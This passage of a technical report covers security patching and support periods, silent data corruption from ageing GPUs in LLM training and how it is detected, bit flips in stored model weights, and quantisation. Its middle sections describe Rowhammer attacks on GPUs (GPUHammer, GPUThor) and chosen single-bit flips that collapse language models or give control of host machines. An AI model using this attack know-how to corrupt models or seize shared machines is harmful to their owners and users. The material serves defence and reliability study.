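A two-day delay before every update would have avoided both incidents. It would also have left a Langflow server open for more than a day after the attacks on it began. A better rule is to let routine releases wait a few days but install a fix for a flaw under attack as soon as a short test allows. Until then, the operator can disconnect the affected program from the internet. Checking hashes and signatures reveals files altered after publication, but it would not have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, because the attackers published them with the project's own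 credentials.

Never updating LiteLLM would not be safe either. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that by September 2026 CISA had listed one of the library's own flaws because attackers were exploiting it.

### Support periods under the Cyber Resilience Act

Operators can install fixes only if the supplier still produces them. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*, an unofficial guide, explains that the period should be longer than five years if people can reasonably expect to use the product for longer. The duty covers the whole product, including components from other developers, so a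 company that sells an image viewer built on PyTorch will also have to deal with flaws in PyTorch.

Another unofficial guide, *Provide security updates throughout the support period*, adds that security fixes must be free of charge and separate from new features. This should make it easier for AI teams to install a fix without changing how their models behave.

The support duty is already law but does not apply until 11 December 2027. The European Commission published its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* about two years earlier to help manufacturers prepare. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it will cover the operating system on the hospital's workstation but not a classifier certified as a medical device. Manufacturers will have to tell customers how long support lasts, so a hospital that keeps its workstations for ten years can check before buying whether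 the fixes will stop after five.

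## Ageing and faulty chips that compute wrong results

The chips in a hospital workstation kept for ten years wear with age, and no software update can undo that wear. Developers of large models have the same problem with thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in training. Some GPUs stop working, which is disruptive but easy to notice, while others keep running and occasionally return a wrong number.

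### How a chip starts to miscalculate

Chips compute with transistors, which are microscopic switches joined by metal connections. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) name four kinds of wear in *LLM-PRISM*. Voltage and heat gradually trap electric charge in a transistor's insulating layer, which makes the transistor switch more slowly. Energetic electrons can damage the same layer, and the insulation may eventually break down completely. In the metal connections, the current moves atoms out of place, which thins the metal and raises its resistance.

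A slow circuit gives wrong results because a chip stores whatever value has arrived at each tick of its clock. At two billion ticks a second, a signal has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get through a circuit before the next tick. If the slowest route takes 460 picoseconds in a new chip and wear slows it by 10%, the signal takes 506 picoseconds. The new value then arrives 6 picoseconds late, so the chip stores an old one.

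Wear slows the signals in a chip, but a worn circuit can still get nearly every sum right and only a few wrong, because signals take longer for some numbers than for others. Similarly, adding 1 to 999,999 on paper means carrying a digit through every column, while adding 1 to 123,456 changes a single digit. Heat or a dip in voltage slows the signals further, so the same sum may fail under heavy load and succeed an hour later.

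A manufacturing defect that escapes the factory's tests can also cause wrong results, either immediately or after some weeks of stress. A brief disturbance, such as a particle of cosmic radiation, can flip a bit without damaging the chip. Repeating the calculation then gives the right answer, whereas a worn or defective chip will keep making errors until someone replaces it.

### What field data show about age

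Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 GPUs that had caused silent data corruption at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Tests before use caught 25% of the company's confirmed cases. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% more within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them more often over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

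They conclude that gradual wear, rather than manufacturing defects, explains this pattern. The cases from about a year into use support this conclusion, but manufacturing defects would explain the half that appeared before or soon after installation at least as well. The percentages are also shares of a small number of cases. Calculating how the risk changes with age would require knowing how many healthy GPUs of each age were in use. The record ends after about 350 days, so it provides little evidence about a three-year-old GPU and none about a ten-year-old workstation.

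There is better evidence that passing disturbances are a minor cause. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations at ByteDance over 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. They reproduced every incident on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes only after days. One faulty GPU passed all diagnostic tests after a reboot but failed again a month later.

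### Crashes and silent errors in large training runs

A crash stops the job or produces an error message, so engineers know that something has gone wrong. Silent data corruption gives no such signal. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, during which the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and six of the 419 to silent data corruption. The time between interruptions was

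54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

for the whole cluster. Multiplying by the number of GPUs gives about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years, for each one. A researcher with a single GPU might therefore never see an interruption. If the rate per GPU stays the same, a job on 100,000 GPUs will stop about every half hour.

Meta's six silent errors in 54 days average one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar estimate from Google, which expected one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Such counts include only errors that somebody noticed. Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found led to a visible failure, so Meta's true number may have been several times higher than six.

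A silent error can also cause a later crash, which may mislead engineers. In one case at ByteDance, a faulty GPU miscounted how many pieces of text it should send to each part of a model. The program stopped several operations later with a message that two grids of numbers had different sizes, but the code that the message pointed to was correct. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers in such cases often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug and suspect the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

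### How a wrong multiplication reaches the shared model

Developers who train on many GPUs usually run many copies of the model, each on different examples. In the forward pass, each copy computes its outputs and the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers to find the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The program then averages the gradients from all copies and uses the average to update the weights identically in every copy.

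Suppose that 1,000 copies should each find a gradient of 0.01 for a certain weight, but a faulty multiplication in one copy flips a bit of the result. The common 16-bit format BF16 stores a number much as scientific notation does, and eight of its bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale. The effect depends on which bit flips:

| Bit flipped in one copy | That copy's gradient | Average over 1,000 copies |
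|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.16 | 0.01015 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 3.4 × 10³³ |

A gradient of 0.16 raises the average by only 1.5%, and later steps will probably correct the small error in the weight. A gradient of 3.4 × 10³⁶ is still harmful after averaging. In both cases, every copy receives the same wrong average, so comparing the copies' weights afterwards will not reveal the error.

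Most training programs also use gradient clipping. They compute the combined size of all the gradients and, if it exceeds a limit, scale every gradient down. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this prevents most of the worst damage, but that if the combined size comes out as infinite, the scaling factor is zero and the program discards the work of every GPU for that step. The gradient of 3.4 × 10³³ would have this effect, because the calculation squares each gradient and the square is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number.

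The weights still move in such a step, because common training methods carry over part of the direction of earlier steps. Without clipping, the outcome can be worse. In one test, a single corrupted gradient stopped training permanently, because the training method divided each weight change by a running measure of past gradients. Once that measure became infinite, every later change was zero.

### Training on machines that really were defective

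Ma and colleagues studied the effects of real defects using 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data and the same order of operations. Any two healthy machines gave identical results, so every difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

Most of the machines made errors very rarely. In the forward pass of one of the model's main components, 13 of the 15 machines got fewer than one in 60,000 values wrong, while the worst got 2.9% wrong. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small. But the overall error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their correct size in a single step.

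The researchers then let the errors accumulate over many pretraining steps. The loss on every defective machine looked the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily further from the correct values. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, after which its weights began to diverge quickly. Machines that made many errors did not drift much faster than those that made few. Ma and colleagues infer that errors only start the divergence and that the training process itself then increases it.

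A defective machine can change the course of training without making the model less accurate. When an existing language model was trained further on sets of exam-style questions, most of the defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers sometimes differed from the healthy machine's model, but no more than the answers of two models trained on the same examples in a different order. On one task, however, a defective machine's loss rose sharply near the end of training, and the finished model answered 0% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model. On other machines, the loss rose in the middle of the run, and the model had time to recover.

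These tests probably exaggerate some effects, because each model trained entirely on one defective machine, with no copies on healthy machines to dilute the errors. They probably also miss other effects, since the runs were short and the pretraining runs never showed the sudden rises in loss that developers of large models have reported.

### Which simulated errors fade and which last

Defective machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose where their errors occur, so three studies from 2026 inserted errors into healthy training runs. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in matrix multiplications. Tyagi and colleagues first simulated thousands of defects in the design of an Nvidia GPU, then reproduced the resulting patterns of wrong numbers in 7,664 training runs. *TrainSDC*, by Xia, Xu and colleagues, altered 100,000 values at a time in one layer of a model, at 1% of the training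 steps.

| Study | Largest model in this comparison (weights) | Errors that mostly faded | Errors that did lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 60 million, on one GPU | Forward pass | Backward pass |
| Tyagi and colleagues | 355 million, on 16 GPUs | Gradients of the weights | Forward pass, and gradients passed between layers |
| Xia and colleagues | 135 million, on several GPUs | Most of the forward pass | Queries and keys in the forward pass; most of the backward pass |

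Queries and keys are the numbers a language model uses to decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Errors in them hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass made the loss jump, but the effect faded as the model continued to train on correct results. A developer who looks only for jumps in the loss would therefore tend to catch the less harmful errors.

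Findings about the forward pass conflict partly because the studies simulated different faults. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, and the effect of a flipped bit in the forward pass often disappears in later calculations. The defects that Tyagi and colleagues reproduced could corrupt a whole block of numbers, in patterns that recurred throughout the run. The number of GPUs also matters, because averaging across 16 GPUs reduces an error in one GPU's weight gradients to a sixteenth, while training on a single GPU involves no such averaging.

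How often errors occur matters more than any of the factors above. In one test by Altenbernd and colleagues, the loss after 1,000 training steps was 4.30 both without errors and with errors in one step in a thousand. It rose to 4.33 with errors in one step in a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten and 7.38 with errors in every step. Tyagi and colleagues found no measurable drop in quality when at most 1% of steps contained errors, but clear damage at 5% and above. Errors early in training did more harm than later ones.

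Most of the 7,664 runs ended with a normal perplexity. In some of the others, the loss jumped and recovered, or jumped so often that the model stopped learning. Some runs ended with a worse model without warning. In a fourth group, the loss stayed normal while the weights drifted, as on the real defective machines. Some models from this group, and some that had recovered from jumps, scored lower on reading tests than models trained without errors, although their perplexity was close to normal.

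The number format largely determined whether a faulty run crashed or produced a damaged model. These are the results for the smaller model, which had 124 million weights:

| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, narrow range) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wide range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

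Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the runs that finished had similar perplexities, but FP8 runs also crashed most often. A developer may still prefer FP8, because losing some hours to a crash is less serious than the risk of a damaged model going into use.

Many training programs stop or skip a step when a result is infinite or "not a number", the code that a chip returns for an impossible calculation such as 0/0. This check directly catches few of the wrong values that a faulty chip produces. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million wrong values. Only 1.01% were infinite or not a number. About half were zero, often because the defect had prevented the calculation, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. An ordinary-looking wrong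 value can lead to an infinite one later, so the check will catch more than 1% of faulty GPUs, but possibly after many steps.

Their results also raise doubts about simulations that flip one bit at a time. Excluding zeros and special codes, fewer than 40% of the wrong values differed from the right one in a single bit. The exponent bits, which did all the measurable harm in the first tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, were the least likely to flip. Studies that choose harmful bits can show the harm an error can do, but they will overstate how often real defects cause that harm.

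### Finding the faulty GPU by repeating the work

Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Operators usually run these tests on every GPU when the loss jumps during a large training run. Some of the defective GPUs failed only in certain operations or with numbers in a certain range. When the researchers repeated the calculations that had exposed each defect, the error appeared every time on some GPUs and once in 100 million tries on others. Temperature, clock speed and memory error counts were all normal.

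Rerunning the training does not settle the question either. Engineers at ByteDance restarted one job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs, at different steps each time. A software bug would normally have shown up at the same step.

ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, repeats the exact computation that went wrong and compares the results from different GPUs. This works only if healthy GPUs produce bit-for-bit identical results, which they don't in ordinary training because they may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of every sum and every message between GPUs, and records the random choices, during all of its production training. This changed the time per training step by less than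 0.01%.

When something looks wrong, the system divides the cluster into two halves, loads the last good checkpoint and gives both halves the same data. Each half computes a short fingerprint of the results as they pass from one group of layers to the next. A mismatch shows which group of machines is at fault, and if there is a tie, a third set of healthy machines breaks it. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. The engineers remove the suspect group and restart the job within an hour.

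The search for the individual GPU then continues separately. The system repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, compares the results layer by layer, and finds the first operation whose output differs. This also takes less than an hour. Checking the whole cluster in this detail would be far too slow, because computing a fingerprint after every operation added 684% to the running time. It could also hide the fault, because the extra work changed the timing on two defective GPUs and made their errors rarer.

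By the time the paper appeared, SDCHunter had dealt with 40 production incidents, which the paper elsewhere counts as 40 defective GPUs. In a comparison of detection methods, it found all the confirmed defective GPUs, while standard hardware tools found 30% and monitoring the loss and gradients found 25%. SDCHunter had helped to confirm which GPUs were defective, which favoured it in this comparison. In a test with artificial errors, where the researchers knew the right answer, it detected 91%.

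The main weakness of this method is that it starts only after somebody notices a problem, so an error that changes the weights without disturbing the loss will not trigger it.

### Checking the calculations during training

The second ByteDance system, AEGIS, looks for errors while training continues. One of its methods is a checksum on matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing time. Suppose a GPU has to multiply two small grids of numbers:

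| A | B | Correct product AB |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these totals gives the same results without using the product, since 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit returns 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 42 and the totals no longer agree. For grids with *n* rows and columns, the full product takes *n*³ multiplications and the check only *n*², so the check adds relatively little computation for large grids.

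Rounding makes this harder. When a GPU rounds its results to 16 bits, the two totals never agree exactly, and the difference can be larger than the error the check should find. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their defective machines and could not detect errors reliably. Lei and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the totals from the 32-bit sums that a GPU keeps internally before it rounds. In their tests, checksums on the rounded results worked as well only when errors were about 10,000 times larger. Rounding may not fully explain why the checksums failed on the defective machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the defects lay outside the matrix multiplication circuits, where such a checksum cannot detect them.

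AEGIS also uses calculations that training repeats anyway. To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should match exactly. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings found six. The comparison found more partly because it covers more kinds of operation.

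Because a suspicious checksum does not prove a fault, AEGIS saves the few numbers it needs to repeat the calculation and repeats it later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other machines. It reports an error only if the two results differ. Over ten training runs on each of eight machines that had caused silent errors before, AEGIS detected all eight machines, while the manufacturer's tests detected two. During the 35 million GPU-hours, other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed because the error was in a part of the program it did not monitor.

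A GPU that makes exactly the same mistake twice could also pass these comparisons, because the two results would match. That may be one reason why every error Lei and colleagues observed was intermittent. SDCHunter avoids this problem by repeating the work on a different GPU.

The costs of the published methods differ widely:

| Method | Extra computing | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, as used in production | 0.86% | Checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications |
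| AEGIS, checking all of them | Up to 2.6% | Leaves out some smaller operations |
| Repeating a step after an unusual change in the weights (Altenbernd and colleagues) | About 1% | Misses errors that change the weights only slightly |
| Computing queries and keys twice, with lighter checks elsewhere (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65% to 6.76% | Assumes that an error will not recur in the same form |
| SDCHunter's fingerprints during a replay | Under 4% | Needs a visible problem to start |
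| Doing every calculation twice | About 100% | Detects errors but cannot tell which result is right |

Running every calculation three times would show which result is right, but it would triple the computation. Few developers would accept this for a whole training run, and methods that need less computation have to leave something unchecked. In tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, repeating suspicious steps brought the final loss back to normal in models of three sizes, the largest with 1.3 billion weights. Without this correction, each error had set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. However, the researchers switched the errors off during the repetition, whereas a defective GPU could produce more errors.

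### Why interruptions are the easier problem

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argued in *Hardware Failures Won't Limit AI Scaling* (2024) that failing hardware will not stop developers from training on much larger clusters. At the failure rate Meta reported, a job on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. If each restart took half an hour, the job would be unworkable. But developers can keep recent checkpoints in the memory of other machines in the cluster, which is much faster to read than ordinary storage. If a restart then took 20 seconds, the job would lose about 11% of its time, a large but tolerable loss.

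Frequent checkpoints work well against crashes, because engineers know when a crash happened and the last checkpoint before it is sound. With silent data corruption, engineers do not know when the error began, and the training program keeps saving the damaged weights, so frequent checkpoints only produce more copies of the error. If the loss jumps hours after the first wrong value, every checkpoint still in the cluster's memory may already be damaged.

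Silent errors also become more frequent as clusters grow. The 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours amount to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours or so, which means a million similar GPUs would produce one roughly every two hours. Removing faulty GPUs helps. ByteDance found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the period and only five in the second. New faults will still appear as the remaining GPUs age. Developers therefore need to check calculations throughout training, and to keep an older checkpoint until they have checked the steps that followed it.

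## Bit errors in the memory that holds a model

A GPU that calculates perfectly still gives wrong results if a weight in its memory has changed. Radiation, wear or an unstable voltage can flip a stored bit, and an attacker can sometimes flip one on purpose. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that lowering a chip's supply voltage can make such errors much more frequent. No training step corrects a wrong weight during inference, so the error affects every answer that uses the weight until somebody reloads the model.

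### How a computer stores a weight

Like BF16, FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent *E* and ten hold the fraction *F*. For ordinary numbers the value is

± (1 + *F* / 1024) × 2^(*E* − 15)

The number 0.5 has *F* = 0 and *E* = 14, or 01110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which of the 16 bits changes:

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
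| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 0.002 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

If a weight of 0.5 is stored in FP16, flipping its highest exponent bit adds 16 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Any other single flip at most doubles it. In BF16, which has three more exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

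The computer stores an 8-bit integer weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a fixed step size. Because the format has no exponent, one flipped bit changes the weight by at most 128 steps. With a step of 1/128, the stored number 64 represents 0.5. Flipping its highest bit gives −64, which represents −0.5.

### Why most flips do nothing and a few destroy a model

Each unit in a network adds up many products of weights and inputs. If one weight in a sum of 1,000 products changes from 0.5 to 0.5005, the total hardly changes. If it changes to 32,768, that product can outweigh the other 999 combined, and later layers receive almost no information about the image. If a bit in the exponent flips from 1 to 0, the weight only shrinks, which is like losing one of the 1,000 products. Many networks also set negative results to zero, which hides many errors in negative weights.

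In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of flipping chosen bits in 19 image classifiers. In every classifier, at least one weight had a bit whose flip removed more than 90% of the classifier's accuracy. In 18 of them, an estimated 40% to 51% of the weights had a bit whose flip removed more than 10% of the accuracy. This was usually the highest exponent bit, one of the 32 bits in each weight. For the classifier VGG16, the researchers estimated that flipping a random bit would remove more than 10% of the accuracy about 1.3% of the time.

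Random errors had seemed less harmful in earlier research. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. If each error had been a random flip with a 1.3% chance of serious damage, about 34 would have been harmful. The small loss therefore probably depended on how Qin and colleagues stored the weights or produced the errors.

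The number format can greatly affect how vulnerable a model is to bit errors. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, 49% of the floating-point weights were vulnerable to a single bit flip, but none of the weights in an 8-bit version were.

### What flips do to language models

A single random bit flip usually does little to a language model. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. When they flipped a bit in a stored weight, average accuracy across the models fell by at most 1.9 percentage points on any set of multiple-choice questions. On the mathematics and programming tests, the largest drops ranged from 2.0 to 5.0 points. Those tests require long answers, and a wrong weight can affect every later token.

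The averages include some much worse cases. The researchers also flipped bits in the model's intermediate results, one position at a time. Microsoft's Phi model normally answered 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63% when the flip was in the highest exponent bit but stayed above 80% for every other position. Among the number formats they compared, models recovered best with integers and worst with BF16.

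A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into "experts" and runs only a few of them for each token, which can leave many weights unused on a given question. In a larger Phi model of this kind, only 20–30% of the experts were active during the tests, and flips in stored weights did less harm. A flip in an unused expert has no effect until a question activates that expert.

Random errors can make a model collapse even when its weights are stored in 8 bits. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested an 8-bit language model with 125 million weights by flipping about three in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 flips per run. Most of the 500 runs ended with nearly normal perplexity, but in 26 it rose above 100. The researchers examined some of the failed runs and found individual flips that could reproduce the collapse on their own.

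Deliberately chosen bit flips are far more destructive than random ones. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) used a single flip to push Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This worked with both BF16 and 8-bit weights. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a language model can fail without any weight taking an extreme value.

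Companies often build products on the same published model, and those products can inherit its weak points. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), researchers chose bits in language models and flipped the same bits in models that add image recognition to them. The models with image recognition lost at least half their accuracy, although the researchers had not searched them for weak points.

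### Rowhammer and attacks on GPUs

Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory without touching the machine or having permission to change the data. Ordinary memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charges leak, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose or gain enough charge to flip its bit. Newer memory chips are designed to detect this and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protection.

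In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first such attack on a separate graphics card. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and tried four of them on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two flips landed in the highest exponent bit and ruined the accuracy of every classifier. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and to 0.02% with the other. The remaining two flips landed in the fraction and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts for each flip and classifier, with the weights at a different place in memory each time. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

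Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two later attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, from April 2026, that gave the attacker control of the whole computer, not just the model. Both require the computer's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, to be switched off. This is a common default. A third attack, GPUBreach, worked even with the IOMMU switched on.

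The number of flips also rose sharply. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared their new attack with the earlier ones, all with error correction switched off:

| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

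The earlier figures come from separate papers, and individual cards vary, so small differences in the table mean little. GPUThor produced no flips on the newer generation of cards the researchers tested, or on cards with either of two other types of memory.

### What error-correcting memory repairs and misses

Each check bit in error-correcting memory records whether a certain group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The groups overlap, so a single flipped bit causes a particular combination of checks to fail, which identifies the bit to flip back. Two flips cause a combination of failures that no single flip could, so the hardware can detect the error but can't identify which bits to correct. Three flips can cause the same failures as one flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and leaves four wrong.

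| Flips in one block | What the hardware does |
|---|---|
| One | Repairs the flip |
| Two | Reports an error that it cannot repair |
| Three or more | May miss the error or make it worse |

This is enough for most accidents, because two random flips rarely land in the same small block, which on the A6000 is probably 16 bytes, or eight FP16 weights. Error correction would also have stopped GPUHammer, whose flips were all isolated. SecurityWeek reports that Nvidia confirmed the GPUHammer findings and pointed customers to error correction. AMD's notice about the attack, *GPUHammer*, describes a similar feature for AMD cards that use this type of memory.

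GPUThor produces so many bit flips that some fall in the same block. In tests on an A6000 with error correction switched on, it caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. At that rate, a cloud server would be out of service about 23% of the time. Lin and colleagues also found one triple flip that the hardware wrongly treated as repaired, and used it to take control of the host computer. A double flip could also be enough to take control when the IOMMU was off, because programs could keep using the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected the error.

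Stronger codes can repair more flips, but they need more memory and more data traffic. Many owners do without even the existing code because it takes up memory and slows programs. The A6000 keeps its check bits in the same memory as everything else, so error correction uses about 6% of the capacity, or 3 GB of 48. It also slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% in tests by Lin and colleagues. For these reasons, systems with such cards leave error correction off by default. Some cloud companies let customers switch it off, and the provider that rented the GPUThor researchers their other cards gave them no way to switch it on.

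Many older and consumer machines don't support memory error correction. In main memory, it typically requires nine chips on a module instead of eight, and manufacturers have mostly reserved this expense for servers and workstations. Newer GPU memory, including the GDDR7 in Nvidia's RTX 5090, has some error correction built into the chips. It repairs single bit flips by default but can fail when several occur together.

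The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise in that count may mean failing memory or an attack. On the tested cards, however, the counter largely stopped after a few thousand errors, and it could record a triple bit flip as an ordinary correction.

### Checking the weights and limiting their effects

Operators of machines without error correction can check the weights in software, using a program that hashes them when it loads them and again at intervals. The program has to hash the copy in memory, because a flip there leaves the file on disk intact. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights occupies 16 GB, and a GPU that reads 800 GB a second needs 0.02 seconds just to read them. Checking before every token would therefore slow the model badly, but checking once a minute could allow up to a minute of wrong answers. If the hash has changed, reloading the file restores the weights,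 although a worn memory cell may soon flip again.

Running the same calculation twice can expose a faulty circuit but not a wrong weight, because both runs use that weight. Checksums on matrix multiplication also miss a wrong weight unless the program saves the totals while the weights are still correct. If a flip turns the 7 in the earlier grid B into 15, the first row of the product adds up to 57 instead of 41. Totals recomputed from the damaged grid also give 57, so the error goes undetected, but the saved totals still give 41.

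Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to the layers where errors did the most harm, which accounted for about 31% of the matrix multiplication work. In their tests, this prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss.

Another defence limits the damage from a flipped bit without detecting it. The program clips each unit's output to a plausible range, so that one enormous weight cannot dominate the result. Hong and colleagues tried this on AlexNet, an image classifier in which about 47% of the weights were vulnerable to a single flip. With a fixed limit of 6, 2.8% remained vulnerable, but accuracy with no bits flipped fell from 56.5% to 39.8%. When they set each layer's limit to the largest output seen on ordinary images, 5.3% remained vulnerable and accuracy did not change. This second method was less effective on VGG16, where it reduced the vulnerable share from 41% to 12%.

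Clipping works only against extreme values. The single bit flip in *SBFA* kept the altered weight within its normal range, so a range check on the weights would miss it, but a hash would reveal it the next time it was verified.

### How realistic the attacks are

The GPU attacks described here require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the model, so someone who can only send the model prompts or X-rays cannot use them. To damage another user's model, as in GPUHammer, the attacker's data must also share a section of memory with the victim's. This can happen when a cloud company divides one GPU's time among several customers. Customers who have a whole GPU to themselves, or whose hardware gives each customer separate memory, cannot be attacked this way.

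On a hospital workstation with a single user, an intruder who can run programs often has easier options, such as replacing the weights file. The attacks matter more on shared university and company machines, where many people are allowed to run programs but should not have full control. GPUThor is a serious threat there because error correction alone did not stop it. It is safer to give users who do not trust each other separate GPUs and to keep the IOMMU switched on.

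Accidental bit flips can occur in any machine and may go unnoticed. Hong and colleagues simulated 300 runs in which Rowhammer flips could land anywhere in the memory of a program running VGG16, and the program crashed only six times. Most of that memory held the model's weights, so a flip was far more likely to change the model than to crash the program.

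## Running models with too little memory, power or precision

Many devices have too little memory to hold a model at its original precision, even when the hardware works properly. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, before it receives any input. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB for everything it runs, so only the 4-bit version is practical there. Data centres face the same problem with larger models. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights need 140 GB at 16 bits and therefore at least two 80 GB GPUs. At 4 bits they need 35 GB and fit on one.

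Real models shrink less than this arithmetic suggests, partly because the compressed file also stores the settings needed to read it. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published measurements for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. One with 14 billion weights shrank from about 28 GB to about 10 GB at 4 bits, rather than to the theoretical 7 GB.

Compression can also save time, because a GPU has to read every weight from memory to produce one token for one user, and shorter weights take less time to read. In measurements that Kadvani and colleagues collected, 4-bit weights made a 14-billion-weight model 2.12 times as fast for a single request. With 256 requests at once, another model became only 1.02 times as fast, because the calculations took longer than the reading.

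### How quantisation rounds a weight

Quantisation stores each weight as a whole number of steps. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give a common formula for the step size *s* with *N* bits:

*s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*N* − 1) − 1)

Here max|*w*| is the largest weight in a group, ignoring its sign. The program divides each weight by *s*, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that. During inference it multiplies the stored number by *s* again. If the largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.2 changes as follows:

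| Bits | Step size | Stored number | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/127, or about 0.008 | 25 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 1/7, or about 0.143 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

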